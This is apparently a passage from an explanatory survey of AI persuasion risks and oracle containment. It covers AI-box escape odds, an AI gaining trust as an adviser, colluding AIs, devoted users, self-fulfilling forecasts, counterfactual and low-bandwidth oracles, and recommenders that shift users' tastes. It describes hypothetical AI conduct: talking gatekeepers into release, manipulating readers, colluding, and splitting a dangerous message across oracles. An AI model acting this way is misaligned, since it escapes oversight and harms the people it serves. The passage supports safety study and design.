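The most direct evidence comes from the box games and from experiments in which chatbots persuaded strangers. The chatbot experiments measure average effects, but an escape needs only one success. Suppose a gatekeeper has a 0.1% chance of giving in on any given day. Over 1,000 days, the chance of at least one release is about 63%. If two such gatekeepers must both agree to a release, and they decide independently, the daily chance falls to one in a million and the chance over 1,000 days to about 0.1%.

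Real gatekeepers would not be fully independent, because the same argument might work on both and they might talk to each other. Still, the calculation suggests that the number of people who must agree matters a lot. Yudkowsky proposed games with a committee of gatekeepers, but left them for others to try. A commenter on the 2024 post argues that prisoners talk to guards every day and rarely talk their way out. Prisoners aren't superintelligent, though, and prisons don't usually let one guard decide to free someone.

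*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI would gain influence by being a very good adviser, so a two-hour argument about release may also be the wrong scenario to consider. After months of correct and useful advice, the AI's reader has good reason to believe its next claim, and checking everything would put them behind competitors who don't. The essay suggests preventing copies of the AI from sharing a large memory across a government, and arranging for rival AIs to report each other's lies. It argues that neither measure would probably be enough, partly because the AIs might collude.

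#### Shifting a population

*Partial value takeover without world takeover* argues that an AI with unusual values might do better by promoting them openly, through writing and videos, than by risking everything on a small chance of seizing control. Human values change over time anyway, and a brilliant, prolific author could influence how they change.

The relevant evidence on how much an AI could influence a mass audience comes from feeds, broadcasting and advertising, where effects per person were mostly small but the audiences were huge. The AI-box experiments are irrelevant to this question. Because this kind of influence needs an audience, restricting who can read the AI's output would block most of it.

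#### Getting willing people to act for it

An AI might not have to change anyone's mind if it can find people who already share its goals, or who become attached to it. In the petition experiments described near the start, most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the petition. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also points to "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions during long conversations with a chatbot and act on them in ways that do them great harm, though it acknowledges that these people are probably more mentally ill than average.

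Average effects are a poor guide to this route. If one user in 10,000 became willing to take serious risks for a chatbot, a service with a million users would have 100 such people. An experiment with 5,000 participants, about the size of the one on X's feed, would probably include none of them. Case reports and companies' records of conversations are better evidence, although it is hard to tell from them whether the AI caused the behaviour.

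#### Making predictions that come true

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 50% chance of failing. If an oracle announces 50%, nobody reacts and the chance stays the same. If it announces 100%, depositors panic and the bank certainly fails. Both forecasts are correct once announced. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls such self-fulfilling forecasts "fixed points".

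Training an oracle for accuracy would nonetheless favor the forecast that causes the panic, even if the oracle doesn't lie or want the bank to fail. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. The 50% forecast gets a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the bank fails, while the 100% forecast gets none because the bank then fails.

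The economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved in 1954 that a public forecast can come true despite people's reactions to it. Often several different forecasts could each come true if published, which lets the oracle choose among them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that the oracle instead report a set of values that treats the self-fulfilling ones even-handedly. This removes the choice, but a range such as 50% to 100% is less useful than a single number. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making predictors compete for a fixed total reward, so that an easily predicted outcome gives none of them an advantage.

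Advice can cause similar trouble. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes an AI that helps someone defend against an attacker. Its advice is so good that the defender can sabotage the attacker first. The two have then switched roles, and it is no longer clear whom the AI should help.

The best evidence on this route comes from cases where people act on published rankings and forecasts, such as the music experiment in which false popularity became real for most songs. Persuasion experiments don't measure it, because what the reader believes may be true.

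### Oracles with a narrower channel

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs that should be safe even if some answer would get the AI released. Both remove the AI's reason or opportunity to give that answer.

#### The counterfactual oracle

This oracle earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks a question whose answer a machine can check later, such as a company's profit next year.
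2. The oracle answers, and a random draw decides what happens to the answer. Suppose there is a 1% chance of hiding it.
3. If the draw hides the answer, no human ever sees it. An automatic system waits for the result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. Otherwise, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down. Only then do people read the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Investors and customers reacted to published predictions, so a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would make 6 if nobody saw a prediction makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if the published prediction is 6. The self-fulfilling prediction is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

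An ordinary oracle, rewarded for the accuracy of what it publishes, would therefore learn to say 10.5, and would raise the company's profit by 75% without anyone having asked it to. The counterfactual oracle faces different rewards, shown here with squared error as the penalty:

| Answer | If people read it (99%) | If nobody reads it (1%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Profit 7.8, reward 0 | Profit 6, reward 0 |
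| 10.5 | Profit 10.5, reward 0 | Profit 6, reward −20.25 |
| A message that would get it released | Oracle may escape, reward 0 | Nobody to persuade, poor score |

Its best answer is 6. Manipulating the reader gains it nothing, because its reward is already fixed at zero whenever there is a reader.

The design has drawbacks. In the experiment, the network learned to predict unpublished profits almost perfectly, but its published predictions stayed wrong by about 30% of the unpublished profit under the formula. The counterfactual answer is sometimes the one people need. For example, an official deciding whether to evacuate a town wants to know how many people a flood would kill without a warning. But the oracle can't predict what would happen if people followed its advice.

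A machine must also be able to score the answers without help. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to be ready to run the trial whenever the draw hides the answer. They can't put the same question to another oracle in the meantime, because the hidden answer would then describe a world in which people had read the other oracle's answer. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if each answer has a 1% chance of being hidden, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 answers it can learn from.

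The guarantee assumes that the AI cares only about this reward and can't tamper with the scoring system. If training has given it some other goal, a reward of zero doesn't stop it from using its answers to pursue that goal.

#### The low-bandwidth oracle

The other design limits what the AI can say. In the extreme case it can answer only yes or no, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone to do anything. More generally, people write a list of answers they consider safe and the AI picks one.

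Some experimental evidence suggests that a narrower channel weakens persuasion. When researchers limited an AI to short, slow messages, it lost its lead over coached debaters. But those messages still had about 55 words each, far more than a low-bandwidth oracle would be allowed.

Several short answers can carry as much information as one long answer. Five yes-or-no answers distinguish 32 possibilities, and ten distinguish 1,024. Suppose people trust any five-bit message but want to choose among 1,024 options. If they ask two oracles for five bits each and can score the answers only together, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require people to score each answer and end the episode before asking the next question. For the same reason, an oracle must not gain from anything that happens after its own episode.

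A short answer can still be self-fulfilling. An oracle that names next week's best-performing share may be right because its answer leads investors to buy that share. The design is safest for questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it.

With some effort, people can ask the oracle vaguer questions. For example, to learn which research project to fund, they could fund the oracle's choice and a random one, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice did. This means funding an extra project each time, and the oracle still can't explain its choice. Someone who wants a proof, a drug design or a plan needs a wider channel.

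Another option is to restrict the subjects an oracle covers. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) considers oracles that only do mathematics, where people can often check the answer, but warns that a larger AI might exploit flaws in such a tool to manipulate its user. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) propose practising with chess. Players would get advice from programs much better than they are, some of them secretly designed to make the players lose. This would show how well people can use advice they can't fully check, though bad chess advice does its harm within one game, while bad policy advice might take years to do so.

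### Recommenders that learn to change their users

Some companies train recommendation systems with rewards that stretch across many answers, which Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule forbids. A short-sighted recommender picks whatever the user is most likely to click now. Many newer ones use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that can reward total engagement over weeks or months. *PrefRec* (2022) describes one that learns what long-term engagement looks like by comparing users' histories.

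Such a system could learn to change people's tastes without anyone telling it to. Imagine a user with broad interests, and two ways of filling their feed for a month:

| Feed | Clicks a day, days 1 to 7 | Clicks a day, days 8 to 30 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varied videos | 3 | 3 | 90 |
| One narrow kind of video | 2 | 5 | 129 |

The narrow feed does worse at first, but after a week the user has developed a taste for it and clicks more. A short-sighted recommender chooses variety because it initially gets three clicks instead of two, while a recommender rewarded for the whole month chooses the narrow feed. It can learn to do this without any concept of taste or manipulation, as long as it has enough data showing that this sequence of videos is followed by more clicks.

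*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on simulated users whose preferences shifted in response to what they saw. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning drove nearly all users' preferences to the same place. A short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, but less far. When users saw random items, their preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

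To score the recommenders, Carroll and colleagues asked how much each user would have valued the same items if their preferences had changed "naturally", as they did with random recommendations. If a user values their feed at 5 but would otherwise have valued it at 2, the recommender gets a penalty of 3. By this measure, the long-run recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a recommender trained to avoid the penalty.

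The penalty can also block harmless changes, such as a user discovering jazz, because nobody can list every acceptable way for tastes to change. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) examines the aim of keeping preferences where they are, which would block even more harmless changes.

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) says that recommenders trained for long-run engagement are "bound" to exploit changes in preferences. The researchers gave their simulated users preferences that a feed could move. The simulation therefore shows that a recommender will find and exploit such preferences if they exist, but not how far a feed can move the preferences of real people.

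*PrefRec* outperformed earlier systems on long-term engagement on a real platform, but this doesn't show that it steered users' preferences, because a recommender can also raise engagement by learning what people already like. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable steering of preferences happens in practice.

Experiments on real users have since tested parts of the question. In a 2026 study by Gauthier and colleagues, X's algorithm led people to follow new accounts, which then kept appearing in their feeds. So a recommender can change what people choose to see later, but the study doesn't show that the algorithm had learned to do this because it increased later engagement. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, also published in 2026, slightly changed people's feelings with rankings whose goals the researchers had chosen.

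A direct test would randomly assign people to a long-run or a short-sighted recommender for several months, then give everyone the same random feed and compare what they chose. If tastes in entertainment are as hard to change as the political attitudes in the feed experiments, the long-run recommender would gain little by trying to change them. But these tastes may well be easier to change, since few people have spent years defending them.
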